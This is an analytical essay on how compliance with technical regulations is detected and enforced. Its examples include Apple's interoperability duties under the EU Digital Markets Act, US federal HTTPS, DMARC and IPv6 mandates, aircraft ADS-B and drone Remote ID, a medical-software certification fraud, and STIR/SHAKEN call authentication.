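The EU's Digital Markets Act puts Apple in a position similar to that of the cable companies. The Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers, and Apple has had to comply since March 2024. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies free and effective access to the hardware and software features of the iPhone and iPad operating systems. The maker of a rival watch or headset should be able to connect it to an iPhone as smoothly as Apple connects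 its own. If Apple complied, its losses would include the advantage that smoother connection gives the Apple Watch and AirPods.

Apple has done quite different things with different parts of this duty.

In March 2025 the European Commission adopted two "specification decisions" that spelled out what Apple had to do. According to the Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, one covers nine features, including notifications on third-party watches, one-tap pairing of headphones, file transfers and media casting. Each feature has its own deadline, the last in June 2027. The versions offered to other companies must work as well as Apple's own and must not require extra steps from users.

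Apple called the EU's new interoperability rules "bad for our products and bad for our European users" (MacRumors, *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'*, 2025) and appealed against them, but it has met the deadlines so far. Heise's *EU final sprint for Apple* reports that Apple delivered the first set of changes just before the end of 2025, with the appeal still pending. The test version of iOS 26.3 let devices other than the Apple Watch receive iPhone notifications. The final versions of this feature and one-tap pairing were due by 1 June 2026, and Daring Fireball's *New DMA Compliance Features for EU Users in iOS 26.5* (2026) reported both in May. Media casting and the full file-transfer feature are due by the end of 2026.

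Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026), a post on a law blog, concluded that Apple had fundamentally reworked its approach to interoperability to comply with the two decisions. The blog was much more critical of Apple's conduct under other parts of the Act, which makes this judgment more persuasive.

A developer who wants anything outside the nine features has to ask Apple. The developer must have an Apple developer account, which costs at least $99 a year, and fill in a detailed request. Apple decides within 20 working days whether the request is eligible. If Apple accepts it, delivery can take up to 24 months. If Apple turns it down, the developer can appeal to an internal review board and then go to an independent conciliator.

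*Apple keeps challenging its interoperability obligations under the DMA* (2026), a summary of a report by the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe, used Apple's public tracker to follow 56 requests made since May 2025. By 22 March 2026 Apple had closed 43 of them. The details of 27 were confidential, and none of the 16 public ones had led to a new solution. Apple turned down ten on technical grounds and rejected others as out of scope or already covered by an existing solution. One developer had asked for just-in-time compilation, which Apple's Safari browser uses to run code faster. Apple replied that iOS did not control this feature for apps other than browsers.

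FSFE took these results as proof that Apple was obstructing the law, but they are weaker evidence than that. Apple can close a rejected request within weeks, but an accepted one would normally stay open for months while engineers built the feature, so after ten months most closed requests would be rejections even under a fair process. The 13 open requests and the 27 confidential ones might also include some successes. FSFE has a stronger point about how Apple draws the boundaries, because Apple makes the initial decision on whether a feature falls under the duty, and it gains by deciding that it doesn't.

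**Browser engines.** Apple long required every browser on the iPhone to use WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Since March 2024 it has allowed other engines in the EU. *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS*, a November 2026 appeal by the campaign group Open Web Advocacy, stated that no browser maker had managed to move its existing EU users to its own engine, and blamed Apple's technical and legal conditions. A permission that nobody can profitably use is like a CableCARD that a customer can order but not get working. Browser makers may also have decided that a separate engine for one region isn't worth the money, although that decision depends partly on Apple's conditions.

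**Siri AI.** In June 2026 Apple announced a rebuilt version of its voice assistant and said that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it with the next release. Its statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, said that EU regulators had rejected all of Apple's proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reported both accounts. Apple said the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had turned down a plan to open up gradually over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching the product, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had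 an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

Both sides agree that Apple wanted 18 months, but they disagree about whether a gradual rollout counts as compliance. Apple planned to release Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers and its Vision headset, which the interoperability duty for iOS and iPadOS doesn't cover. This suggests the duty influenced Apple's decision, though it doesn't show that Apple's security concerns were sound.

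Apple may also have lost little by withholding the product. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argued in November that Apple was probably using the EU as an excuse for unfinished software, since the test version still lacked many languages, including German. The assistant was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU then, but Apple had begun to describe its talks with the Commission as constructive, and mobiFlip guessed at a release in spring 2027.

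According to the European Commission, a specification decision carries no fine because it doesn't find that a company has broken the law. A company that ignores one risks a separate non-compliance case, with a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Apple had sales of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $39 billion.

The one fine Apple received under the Act in its first years concerned a different duty and was about 1.5 percent of the ceiling. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* reports that in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple first responded with a new set of charges on such sales, which Wolters Kluwer considered incompatible with the Commission's decision. Stanciuc's *Apple caves on EU App Store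 fees to end the DMA fight* (2026) reports that in August 2026, sixteen months after the fine, Apple announced that it would drop its fee for each app installation and cut its commission on in-app purchases to 26 percent.

Wolters Kluwer attributes much of the gatekeepers' caution to the courts. A gatekeeper that expects judges to overturn the Commission's reading of the Act has less to fear from that reading, and in 2024 and 2025 most gatekeepers changed little while they waited. In July 2026 the EU's General Court upheld Apple's status as a gatekeeper but did not rule on whether the interoperability duty was lawful, because it found that Apple could not raise that argument in a case about its status (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026).

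This kind of doubt lowers p, just as a shortage of inspectors does. If courts overturned half of all fines, logging would pay for the maker of the recruitment software only once the chance of a fine reached 50 percent, instead of 25 percent.

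## Finding out who can check, and at what cost

A company has little to fear from a fine if nobody can tell that it broke the rule. The chance of a penalty, p in the deterrence condition, depends first on what access someone needs to detect the breach and how much checking costs.

### Four places to check from

Some breaches are visible to anyone. A customer can see whether a phone has a USB-C port, and a researcher can test from home whether a website encrypts its connections. These checks cost almost nothing, require no permission and can happen on any day, so a company can't prepare for them. But they only cover what is visible from outside, so the researcher can't see what the website's owner does with a visitor's data after receiving it.

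A checkpoint is a party that sees the required signal during its normal business and can refuse service when the signal is missing. An airline that looks at passports before boarding is a checkpoint for visa rules. The check adds little to the airline's existing work, and a traveller without a visa loses the trip immediately, without a court being involved. Checkpoints work badly when refusing service costs them money, as it does when a bar turns away young customers.

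Other breaches are discovered only when an inspector enters the premises, opens the records or tests the product in a laboratory. Inspections can be thorough, but each one takes hours or days of skilled work, so an authority can inspect only a sample. Companies also often know when the inspector is coming.

Where nobody checks compliance, the authority has only the company's word, usually a signed form. This arrangement is the cheapest and weakest, but it has some value because submitting a false form may itself be an offence and an employee may expose it. The GOSIP mandate, under which each agency judged its own purchases, worked largely this way.

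Checking that a required feature is present can be easier than checking that it is used. Any buyer could learn from the manual that a television contained a V-chip, but finding out whether parents had switched it on required a survey.

### Three internet standards for the same agencies

Between 2005 and 2020 the US government ordered its own agencies to adopt several internet standards. The agencies were the same each time, and most of the orders came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House. The cases differed mainly in the cost of complying and how easily outsiders could check whether agencies had complied.

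In June 2015 OMB told agencies in memorandum M-15-13 to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, by the end of 2016. A short program can check compliance. It requests a site's unencrypted address and records whether the server redirects to an encrypted one, whether the site's certificate is valid, and whether the server instructs browsers to use only encrypted connections on later visits. The government ran such a scan and published each agency's results on a dashboard called Pulse.

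About 30 percent of federal domains supported HTTPS when the order came out. By the deadline, roughly 70 percent did, and about 60 percent forced visitors to use it. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave the remaining sites 120 days to comply and added an email requirement.

That duty was to adopt DMARC, a protection against forged sender addresses. The owner of a domain publishes a short record telling other mail systems whether to deliver messages that fail an authenticity check ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). A record set to "none" takes minutes to publish and blocks nothing. Before publishing "reject", an agency has to find every office and contractor that sends mail in its name, or it will lose genuine messages.

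DHS set two deadlines so that agencies could not stop at the minimum. They had 90 days to publish any DMARC record and a year, until 16 October 2018, to reach "reject". Because the records are public, anybody could see which setting an agency had chosen. Before the directive, about a fifth of federal domains had a DMARC record. Around the final deadline, about three quarters were at "reject", according to scans by the email security company Agari.

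IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, went much worse. In 2005 OMB ordered agencies to make their network backbones ready for it by June 2008. Agencies met that target by showing that the backbone could carry IPv6 traffic, and many then kept running their networks as before. In 2010 OMB told agencies to support IPv6 on public websites, mail and other outward-facing services by September 2012, and on internal computers that connect to the public internet by September 2014. NIST scanned the public services, and at the 2012 deadline about a fifth of federal websites worked over IPv6.

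The third attempt, memorandum M-21-07 of November 2020, moved the target to devices inside the agencies' networks. OMB wanted 20 percent of them to run on IPv6 alone by the end of the 2023 fiscal year, 50 percent a year later and 80 percent by September 2025. An outsider can't count the machines behind an agency's firewall, so the figure depends on the agency's own inventory, and some agencies had no good inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the Defense Department had finished 6 of the 18 IPv6 tasks it had planned to complete by March of that year.

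| Requirement | Deadline | Who could measure it | Result around the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6-ready backbone | June 2008 | The agency | Agencies reported success; little use followed |
| IPv6 on public services | September 2012 | Anyone | About 20% of websites |
| HTTPS on public websites | December 2016 | Anyone | About 70% of domains supported it |
| DMARC set to "reject" | October 2018 | Anyone | About 75% of domains |
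| 80% of devices on IPv6 alone | September 2025 | The agency | No outside count possible |

Visibility to outsiders can't explain the 50-point gap between agencies' compliance with HTTPS and with the 2012 IPv6 target. Outsiders could see both equally well, and NIST published the IPv6 results.

Most of the difference between HTTPS and IPv6 adoption probably comes from IPv6's higher cost and lack of any benefit. HTTPS certificates became free in late 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them, and browser makers were starting to warn users about unencrypted pages. IPv6 meant upgrading firewalls and monitoring tools, retraining staff and running two protocols side by side, and visitors noticed no difference because they could still reach the site the old way. Timing and authority account for some of the rest. DHS gained the power to issue binding directives only in 2014, too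 late to enforce the 2012 IPv6 target.

Visibility seems to matter more when compliance takes a moderate amount of work. Moving to "reject" took real work and agencies faced no fines for missing the deadline, but three quarters of domains got there within a year. A public scan showed superiors, journalists and members of Congress which agencies were late. Public scanning also caught lapses after the deadline. During the government shutdown of January 2019, the internet services company Netcraft found that more than 80 certificates on federal websites had expired with nobody at work to renew them.

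Even a public scan misses any address that isn't on its list. Pulse at first counted only parent domains, such as an agency's main address. A parent domain can have hundreds of subdomains, so an agency could look finished while many of them remained unencrypted.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires two kinds of aircraft to broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft use ADS-B, a system in which a transmitter sends the plane's satellite-derived position about once a second. The FAA adopted the ADS-B rule in 2010 and gave owners until 1 January 2020 to comply. The rule applies in busier airspace, including the areas around large airports and almost everything above 10,000 feet.

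Air traffic controllers can check compliance because they already receive the broadcast, which they use to keep planes apart. FAA computers check whether each transmission meets the required accuracy. Controllers also have radar, so they can see a plane that isn't broadcasting and notice the missing signal. An owner without the equipment can request permission for a particular flight, but has to do it online at least an hour ahead, since controllers don't grant it over the radio.

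At the start of 2020 the FAA's receivers had logged working transmitters on roughly 100,000 US aircraft. The agency's survey put the active general aviation fleet (everything except airlines and the military) at a little over 210,000. That makes coverage a bit under half, but this isn't a compliance rate, because an owner who stays out of the busy airspace doesn't need a transmitter. The share must be far higher among planes that regularly use large airports, since their owners would otherwise have to ask permission for every trip.

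There is indirect evidence that other people trust the signal. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that the waivers the FAA had approved for drones to fly out of their operator's sight mostly relied on ADS-B to avoid crewed aircraft. Drone companies told the auditors it worked better than cameras, microphones or radar. They still need those other sensors because many planes at low altitude lawfully don't broadcast.

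The checkpoint does not apply to aircraft that the FAA exempts. Since 2019, the agency has let government aircraft on sensitive missions turn off their ADS-B broadcasts. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, was not broadcasting ADS-B, although it appeared on radar.

### Drones

The FAA chose a different system for drones, called Remote ID, which it describes as a digital licence plate. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to transmit an identifier, its position and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. An owner can comply by buying a drone with the function built in, attaching a separate broadcast module, or flying without either only inside an FAA-recognised area, typically a model aircraft club's field.

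The rule came out in January 2021 and required pilots to comply from 16 September 2023. Four days before the deadline, the FAA announced a six-month delay in enforcement because modules were scarce and it had not finished processing the applications for exempt areas. It began enforcing the rule on 16 March 2024.

A phone can pick up the broadcast, but three things make checking difficult in practice. The first is range. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-commissioned study by a university consortium, placed seven receivers at five sites in Indiana and Florida, and two thirds of all messages came from within a mile of the receiver. Flights typically lasted less than 35 minutes, so anyone farther away has little time to get within range.

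The broadcast also omits the owner's name. It carries a serial number that only the FAA can match to an owner. GAO's *Drones* (2024), based on interviews with a non-representative sample of 23 law enforcement and drone organisations, found that the police agencies among them knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation.

This has improved slowly, and for the first two years of enforcement a pilot without Remote ID had little reason to expect anyone to come and check. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, the FAA had built an interface for looking up registrations by January 2026 and was showing police how to use an application for it that March. DHS had expected to finish its own application by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for news of it in 2026. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission waived some of its equipment rules so that state and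 local police could start using counter-drone systems sooner, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026).

Researchers can't easily establish how many pilots comply. The ASSURE receivers logged 3,216 drones, and a follow-up study, reported by DroneXL (2026), used 166 sensors at 64 sites. Neither study can produce a compliance rate, because drones that don't broadcast never enter the data. No system detects these silent drones the way radar detects crewed aircraft, so to calculate the true share, researchers would have to find them by other means at the same sites.

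Registration records are a rougher measure. According to figures the FAA gave ASSURE in April 2025, 207,665 of 415,095 commercial drone registrations, or 50 percent, listed Remote ID equipment. For recreational registrations the share was 139,166 of 456,169, or 31 percent. A listed serial number doesn't prove that the drone transmits, and some owners may have the equipment but not have updated their entry.

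The recreational figure is much harder to interpret because many hobbyists lawfully fly without the equipment. FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024* is based on answers from about a quarter of the 97,857 registered owners contacted. Of the recreational pilots, 16 percent made at least nine tenths of their flights inside the exempt areas. Pilots who flew mostly in those areas also owned more aircraft, 10 on average against 2.5 for the others. Together, these numbers suggest that about half of all recreational aircraft belong to people who mainly fly where the equipment isn't required. A low share of equipped aircraft would then be consistent with quite good compliance.

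The commercial figure is more reliable, since owners must register each drone separately and few commercial jobs take place on a club field. But 36 percent of survey respondents on the commercial register flew only for fun, and 8 percent hadn't flown at all. The best available estimate for commercial drones a year after enforcement began is probably about half, with a wide margin of error.

Registration records look worse for heavier drones. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law, the firm of an aviation attorney who works with drone operators, searched the FAA's aircraft register for four makes, most of them known for crop-spraying drones. Serial numbers of Remote ID equipment begin with a code for the manufacturer, so the firm could compare each entry with the codes in the manufacturers' declarations to the FAA. About 62 percent of the 7,459 drones appeared not to comply. The result doesn't necessarily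 apply to drones in general, because the attorney picked makes he deals with daily. Some owners may also have fitted a module but registered the wrong number.

Among the 4,630 drones in that data whose serial number didn't match a built-in system, 18 (0.4 percent) listed a separate module. The FAA's own figures fit this pattern, since built-in equipment made up 81 percent of the Remote ID entries on the commercial register. Owners comply without doing anything when the maker builds the function in. These owners had to learn about the rule, buy a module and register it, and almost none did, although a module costs little compared with a crop-spraying drone.

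Some manufacturers fell short too. Shortly before enforcement began, the drone-detection company SkySafe tested products from seven manufacturers. It graded DJI, the market leader, "Minor Issues" and three others, SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec, "Not Compliant" (company announcement carried by ASDNews, 2024). SkySafe sells detection equipment, so it has an interest in the subject. DJI's grade matters most in practice because more than 96 percent of the drones that the follow-up sensors picked up were DJI's.

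Pilots who do broadcast their position don't seem very worried about it. DroneXL reports that 58 percent of the detected flights in mapped zones around airports exceeded the zone's altitude limit. Some of those pilots may have had special permission, which the sensors can't show, but the rest were breaking the limit while broadcasting their position as another rule requires.

Crewed aircraft have a better compliance record than drones, even though their owners paid more to comply. Their equipment commonly cost a few thousand dollars at first, and the cheapest units were under $2,000 by 2020, while a drone module costs perhaps $100 to $200. The checkpoint is the most plausible reason for the better record, but the two groups differ in other ways. Aircraft owners had almost ten years to prepare, they hold licences and see a mechanic every year, and with a suitable receiver they get free traffic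 and weather information in the cockpit. Many drone owners bought their drones in a shop and have had no contact with the FAA beyond a web form.

*TBRD* (2025), a proposal for adding authentication to Remote ID, points out that the rules don't require it, so a receiver can't tell a genuine broadcast from a forged one. ADS-B has the same weakness, but a controller can compare the claimed position with radar, while a police officer receiving Remote ID on a phone has nothing to compare it with. Ship tracking, which also uses position broadcasts, has had false positions too.

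### Tests that the seller can prepare for

A buyer who can't inspect a product can rely on a conformance test that someone else has run. The value of a pass depends on what the test covers and whether the maker knew the test cases beforehand.

A product can honestly pass a test that doesn't measure what its users need. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* describes flights with several Remote ID modules on the market. Signals dropped out well short of the advertised range, and updates became irregular in flight. Yet every module met the technical standard, the weakest by transmitting close to the minimum power. Police who relied on the certificate would be counting on reliable reception at a distance, which the standard barely covers.

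The US Justice Department accused eClinicalWorks, which sells software for patients' medical records, of cheating. From 2011 the government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt such software, often tens of thousands of dollars per doctor, provided an approved body had certified it. Among other things, the software had to be able to use standard drug codes, so that a prescription written in one system would mean the same thing in another. The testers checked this by asking for particular drugs.

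The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks never built the ability to look up any code in the full database, and that its staff instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software. The product passed, and doctors who bought it then told the government, in good faith, that they were using certified technology. The department also alleged that the software did not reliably check for dangerous drug combinations, and that its audit log, which records what each user does, was inaccurate.

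In May 2017 the company and three of its founders agreed to pay $155 million, without admitting liability. A developer and two project managers paid smaller sums. The company also had to accept five years of outside oversight of its software quality and give customers corrected versions for free. The certifying body had not discovered the faults. Brendan Delaney, a technician who worked for New York City while it was installing the software, noticed them and filed a whistleblower suit in 2015. He received about $30 million of the settlement.

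The drug code test failed because its questions were predictable. Suppose the full database holds 100,000 codes and the software handles 16 of them. The software passes every time if the tester always asks for those 16, but has a 99.98 percent chance of failing if the tester picks a single code at random. Random testing takes more codes to catch software with smaller gaps. Software that handles 95 percent of all codes passes a test of 10 random codes 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), and the tester needs about 60 codes to bring that below 5 percent.

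Random questions help only if the maker can't recognise the test. A product can be built to behave differently when it detects a tester, so the tester also has to buy it as a customer would and use it under ordinary conditions.

### Estimating the chance of a penalty

The cases suggest a way to put a number on p for a duty that is too new to have a record.

1. Describe the breach in one sentence, at the level that matters. "The company has no logs" and "the logs don't show why the software rejected an applicant" are different breaches with different chances of discovery.
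2. List everyone who could notice: outsiders with a scanner, checkpoints, inspectors, customers, people the product harmed, and employees.
3. For each of them, estimate four shares over one year: the chance that they look, that they recognise the breach if they look, that the authority hears about it, and that a penalty follows and survives an appeal. Multiply the four.
4. Combine the routes. If they are roughly independent, p is 1 minus the product of each route's chance of failing.
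5. Repeat the estimate for the cheapest version of formal compliance.
6. Compare the answer with what the authority, or the most similar one, has done before. If it has fined three companies in five years and the estimate implies fifty, the estimate is wrong.

The example is again the company that makes the software for ranking job applicants. Its breach is keeping no logs at all. All the shares below are invented.

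| Route | Looks | Recognises the breach | Authority hears | Penalty follows | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 5% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Rejected applicant demands the record | 10% | 95% | 50% | 60% | 2.9% |
| Employee reports the company | 100% | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |

Together, the three routes give a p of about 7 percent a year (1 − 0.964 × 0.971 × 0.99), far below the 25 percent at which logging began to pay for this company. If the company instead installs a log that records almost nothing useful, the inspector might recognise the breach 10 percent of the time and the applicant's lawyer 40 percent, which would bring p below 3 percent.

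Doubling the number of inspections would raise the first figure only to about 11 percent. The estimate is most sensitive to the smallest share in each row, which for an inspector is usually the chance of visiting at all. It also helps to run the calculation with a low and a high guess for every share. If compliance pays at one end of the range but not at the other, the forecast should be that the outcome is uncertain.

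A checkpoint enters the calculation separately from p, because its refusal costs the company money whether or not an authority ever hears of the breach. Suppose the ranking software earns €2 million a year before the cost of logging, proper logs cost a net €500,000, and some customers won't buy the software without seeing a sample log they can follow. If those customers account for more than a quarter of the earnings, the company does better with proper logs even if p is zero.

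An authority can sometimes add such a checkpoint to an existing process. Rupprecht Law suggested that FAA staff who approve new models of heavy drone should first confirm that the maker has declared a built-in Remote ID system. The attorney estimated that this would add one box to a checklist, and it would catch models without the system before thousands of farmers had bought them.

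## Looking for the gaps in a chain of parties

A drone's owner alone decides whether it broadcasts its identity, but a phone call may cross the networks of four or five companies. A signal attached at the start of the call reaches the other end only if every company on the way passes it on, so one company can fully comply with the law and the next can still drop the signal. Signed metadata on a picture is lost in the same way when an app deletes it before posting the file.

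The fullest record of a duty like this comes from American telephone companies. Scammers often spoof calls, making a false number, such as that of the recipient's bank, appear on the recipient's phone. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing the caller's number. The large companies had to start by the end of June 2021.

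### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose a dental practice calls a patient. The practice's phone company, known as the originating company, sends a short message through the network to ask the patient's phone company to ring the phone. On networks that use the internet protocol (IP), this message has room for extra information, including a signature.

1. The originating company judges how well it knows the customer and the customer's right to the number, and picks a level: A, B or C.
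2. It puts the number and the level into a small packet of data, signs the packet with a secret key and attaches it to the message, along with the location of a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
3. The companies in the middle pass the message on with the packet intact.
4. The patient's company fetches the public key, checks the signature and compares the signed number with the one in the message. If somebody changed the number on the way, the two don't match.

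The patient's company can then use the result in deciding whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

The level is an attestation, a signed statement in which one party vouches for the identity or rights of another. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, sets out the criteria.

| Level | Did the signing company put the call on the IP network? | Can it identify its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
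|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Usually no, as when it brings in a call from abroad | No | No |

A company needs a digital certificate to sign calls. An industry board called the Governance Authority sets the conditions, and a contractor issues a token to each company that meets them. The company exchanges the token for certificates at one of 11 approved suppliers. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token soon loses the ability to sign.

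A company may hire a specialist to sign its calls. Since 18 September 2025, according to the law firm Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News Regulatory Update* (2025), it has had to make sure those calls carry its own certificate, so that the signature identifies the company responsible for the call and not the contractor. The company must also choose the attestation level itself.

### Where signatures disappear

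Many American phone networks still use older circuits, whose signalling system cannot carry the packet. If a call crosses even one of these circuits, it loses its signature and doesn't regain it on returning to an IP network.

The current rules fix only part of this problem. When the originating company hands over an unsigned call, the first company in the middle must sign it, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller. If the call then crosses an older link further on, that signature is lost too, and nobody has to replace it.

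Exemptions opened more gaps. Congress exempted the parts of a network that don't run on IP. The FCC gave companies with 100,000 lines or fewer until June 2023 to start signing. It later moved the date up to June 2022 for small companies without lines of their own, which it considered a likely source of illegal calls. Two other extensions, one for companies that can't get a token and one for small satellite phone companies, were still running in 2026.

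Resellers that don't control the network equipment have no duty to sign. The wholesale company that carries their calls signs them instead, but it often knows only the reseller, not the person calling.

FCC staff found 338 companies claiming the token exemption without properly explaining why it applied to them. Of these, 272 said they didn't control the network equipment, which is grounds for a different exemption.

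### The chain calculation

If a call crosses four links and each link keeps the signature 90 percent of the time, about 66 percent of calls (0.9⁴) arrive signed. About a third arrive unsigned, even though every company can report a 90 percent success rate.

| Each link keeps the signature | 2 links | 4 links | 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 81% arrive | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
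| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

For 90 percent of calls to arrive signed over four links, each link would have to keep about 97.4 percent.

One bad link can lose more signatures than all the others combined. If three links each keep 99 percent of signatures and the fourth keeps 50 percent, about 49 percent of calls arrive signed. Perfecting one of the good links would add about half a percentage point, while bringing the bad one up to 99 percent would nearly double the total.

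The multiplication assumes that losses at different links are unrelated. Suppose each of the four links fails to carry the signatures of 10 calls in every 100. If the same 10 calls are affected at every link, because they all go to one rural area with old equipment, 90 arrive signed. If a different 10 are affected at each link, only 60 do. The multiplied figure, 66 percent, lies between these extremes.

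### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, has published monthly figures since April 2021. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had recorded, up from 42.7 percent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026*.

The table adds the share of A-level calls among the ten companies whose signed calls include the highest proportion of robocalls (automated calls).

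| Month | Calls arriving signed | A-level share among the ten heaviest robocall signers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38.0% | 89.4% |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 88.1% |
| March 2026 | 42.7% | 89.8% |
| April 2026 | 42.3% | 63.8% |
| May 2026 | 45.6% | 97.4% |
| June 2026 | 48.8% | 97.4% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 98.6% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 71% |

TransNexus doesn't explain the jump between April and August. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from May 2026* attribute most of that month's rise to A-level calls, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* show that the biggest rise came in July. From April to August, the share of calls arriving at level A or B rose from 31.3 to 39.5 percent, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Only the originating company may sign at those levels, so most of the extra signatures probably stayed with their calls from origin to destination.

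New signers can't explain much of it. The number of companies that TransNexus saw signing calls grew by only about 4 percent between April and August and was still below its February level. More likely, existing signers sent more of their calls entirely over IP or signed a larger share of them. The sample may also have changed. TransNexus sees only calls that reach its own customers, so one large new customer with modern connections could move the average.

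A small improvement at each link could account for the rise from 42.7 to 54.8 percent. If every call crossed four equal links, each would need to improve only from about 81 to 86 percent.

Before the jump, more companies were obtaining tokens while the share of signed calls stagnated or fell, so anyone counting tokens would have seen steady progress. TransNexus blamed older links, and in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* it suspected that some companies were using them deliberately to hide who had signed a call. Ordinary cost-cutting would produce the same pattern, since many companies send each call by the cheapest route.

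TNS (2026), a report by a company that sells call analytics to phone companies, found that 85 percent of calls between the seven largest US carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent of calls between smaller carriers. The share between the largest carriers was already 85 percent in 2023 (TNS 2024) and was 86 percent in 2024 (TNS 2025). Three years of effort by the companies with the most money to spend have therefore left about 15 percent of these calls unsigned. Between smaller carriers, the signed share fell by nearly a quarter in 2024.

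TNS attributes the difference to the smaller carriers' slower move to IP. TNS sells those carriers a service for making that move, so it has an interest in this explanation, but TransNexus and the FCC point to the same cause. The two companies' figures can't be combined into a national average because TNS breaks its numbers down by type of carrier, while TransNexus reports one figure for calls reaching its customers.

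### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which company signed the call and that nobody changed the number afterwards, but not whether the company chose the right level. Even a correct A means only that the caller has a right to use the number, and a fraudster can rent a number legitimately.

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 of these calls, which displayed a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had accepted a general assurance from its customer that the customer would use only numbers it had a right to. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle.

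Several industry analyses filed with the FCC suggest that wrong levels are common. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which no caller can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from such numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57 percent.

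The FCC mainly blames vague criteria, since the technical standard leaves each company to decide what shows a customer's right to a number. Numeracle, a company that works on caller identity, gave a less charitable explanation. It said originating companies earn money from call volume and have little reason to question a customer who makes many calls. In terms of the deterrence condition, careful vetting loses the originating company money and customers, while most of the benefit goes to people on other companies' networks.

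The figures for the ten heaviest robocall signers fit either explanation, but they are volatile. The A-level share among them was 98.6 percent in July and 71 percent in August, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* put it at 63.8 percent. TransNexus ranks companies by the proportion of robocalls in their signed traffic, so a small company can easily enter or leave the list, and replacing one of the ten can change the share a lot.

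Even the low August figure offers little comfort. Of all the calls in TransNexus' data that arrived with a level that month, about 71 percent also had an A. The worst signers were thus vouching fully for their callers about as often as everyone else. (The three levels together cover 47.5 percent of calls, and TransNexus doesn't say why this is less than the 54.8 percent that arrived signed.)

The levels still carry some information. In August, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of A-level calls, 3.8 percent of B-level calls and 7.8 percent of C-level calls. A patient's phone company would be right to trust an A more than a C, but wrong to treat an A as proof that a call isn't a robocall.

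The signer's name may be more useful than the signature's level. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose founder campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analysed. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, an analysis of the industry's efforts to trace suspicious calls to their source, found that many of the traced calls carried signatures that nobody should have trusted. It recommends judging each signing company by its record. This works only for calls that still have a signature when they arrive, and by ZipDX's count the originating company had signed only about 65 percent of traced calls.

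### The loopholes the FCC wants to close

Trusty (2026) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that companies' adherence to the framework had "at times been inconsistent". The FCC had just voted, on 20 May 2026, to propose changes including the following.

| Gap | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A company uses an older link although an IP route is available | The company may not do this intentionally |
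| A company sends unsigned calls over IP | The next US company must block them, except for emergency and other public safety calls |
| A call loses its signature on an older link | Any company in the middle that moves the call back to IP must sign it |
| A wholesale company signs for a reseller's callers, whom it doesn't know | The reseller that serves the caller chooses the level, and the wholesale company signs with it |
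| Companies accept weak evidence of a customer's right to a number | A general promise is no longer enough for an A |
| Companies claim they can't get a token | The FCC repeals this exemption |

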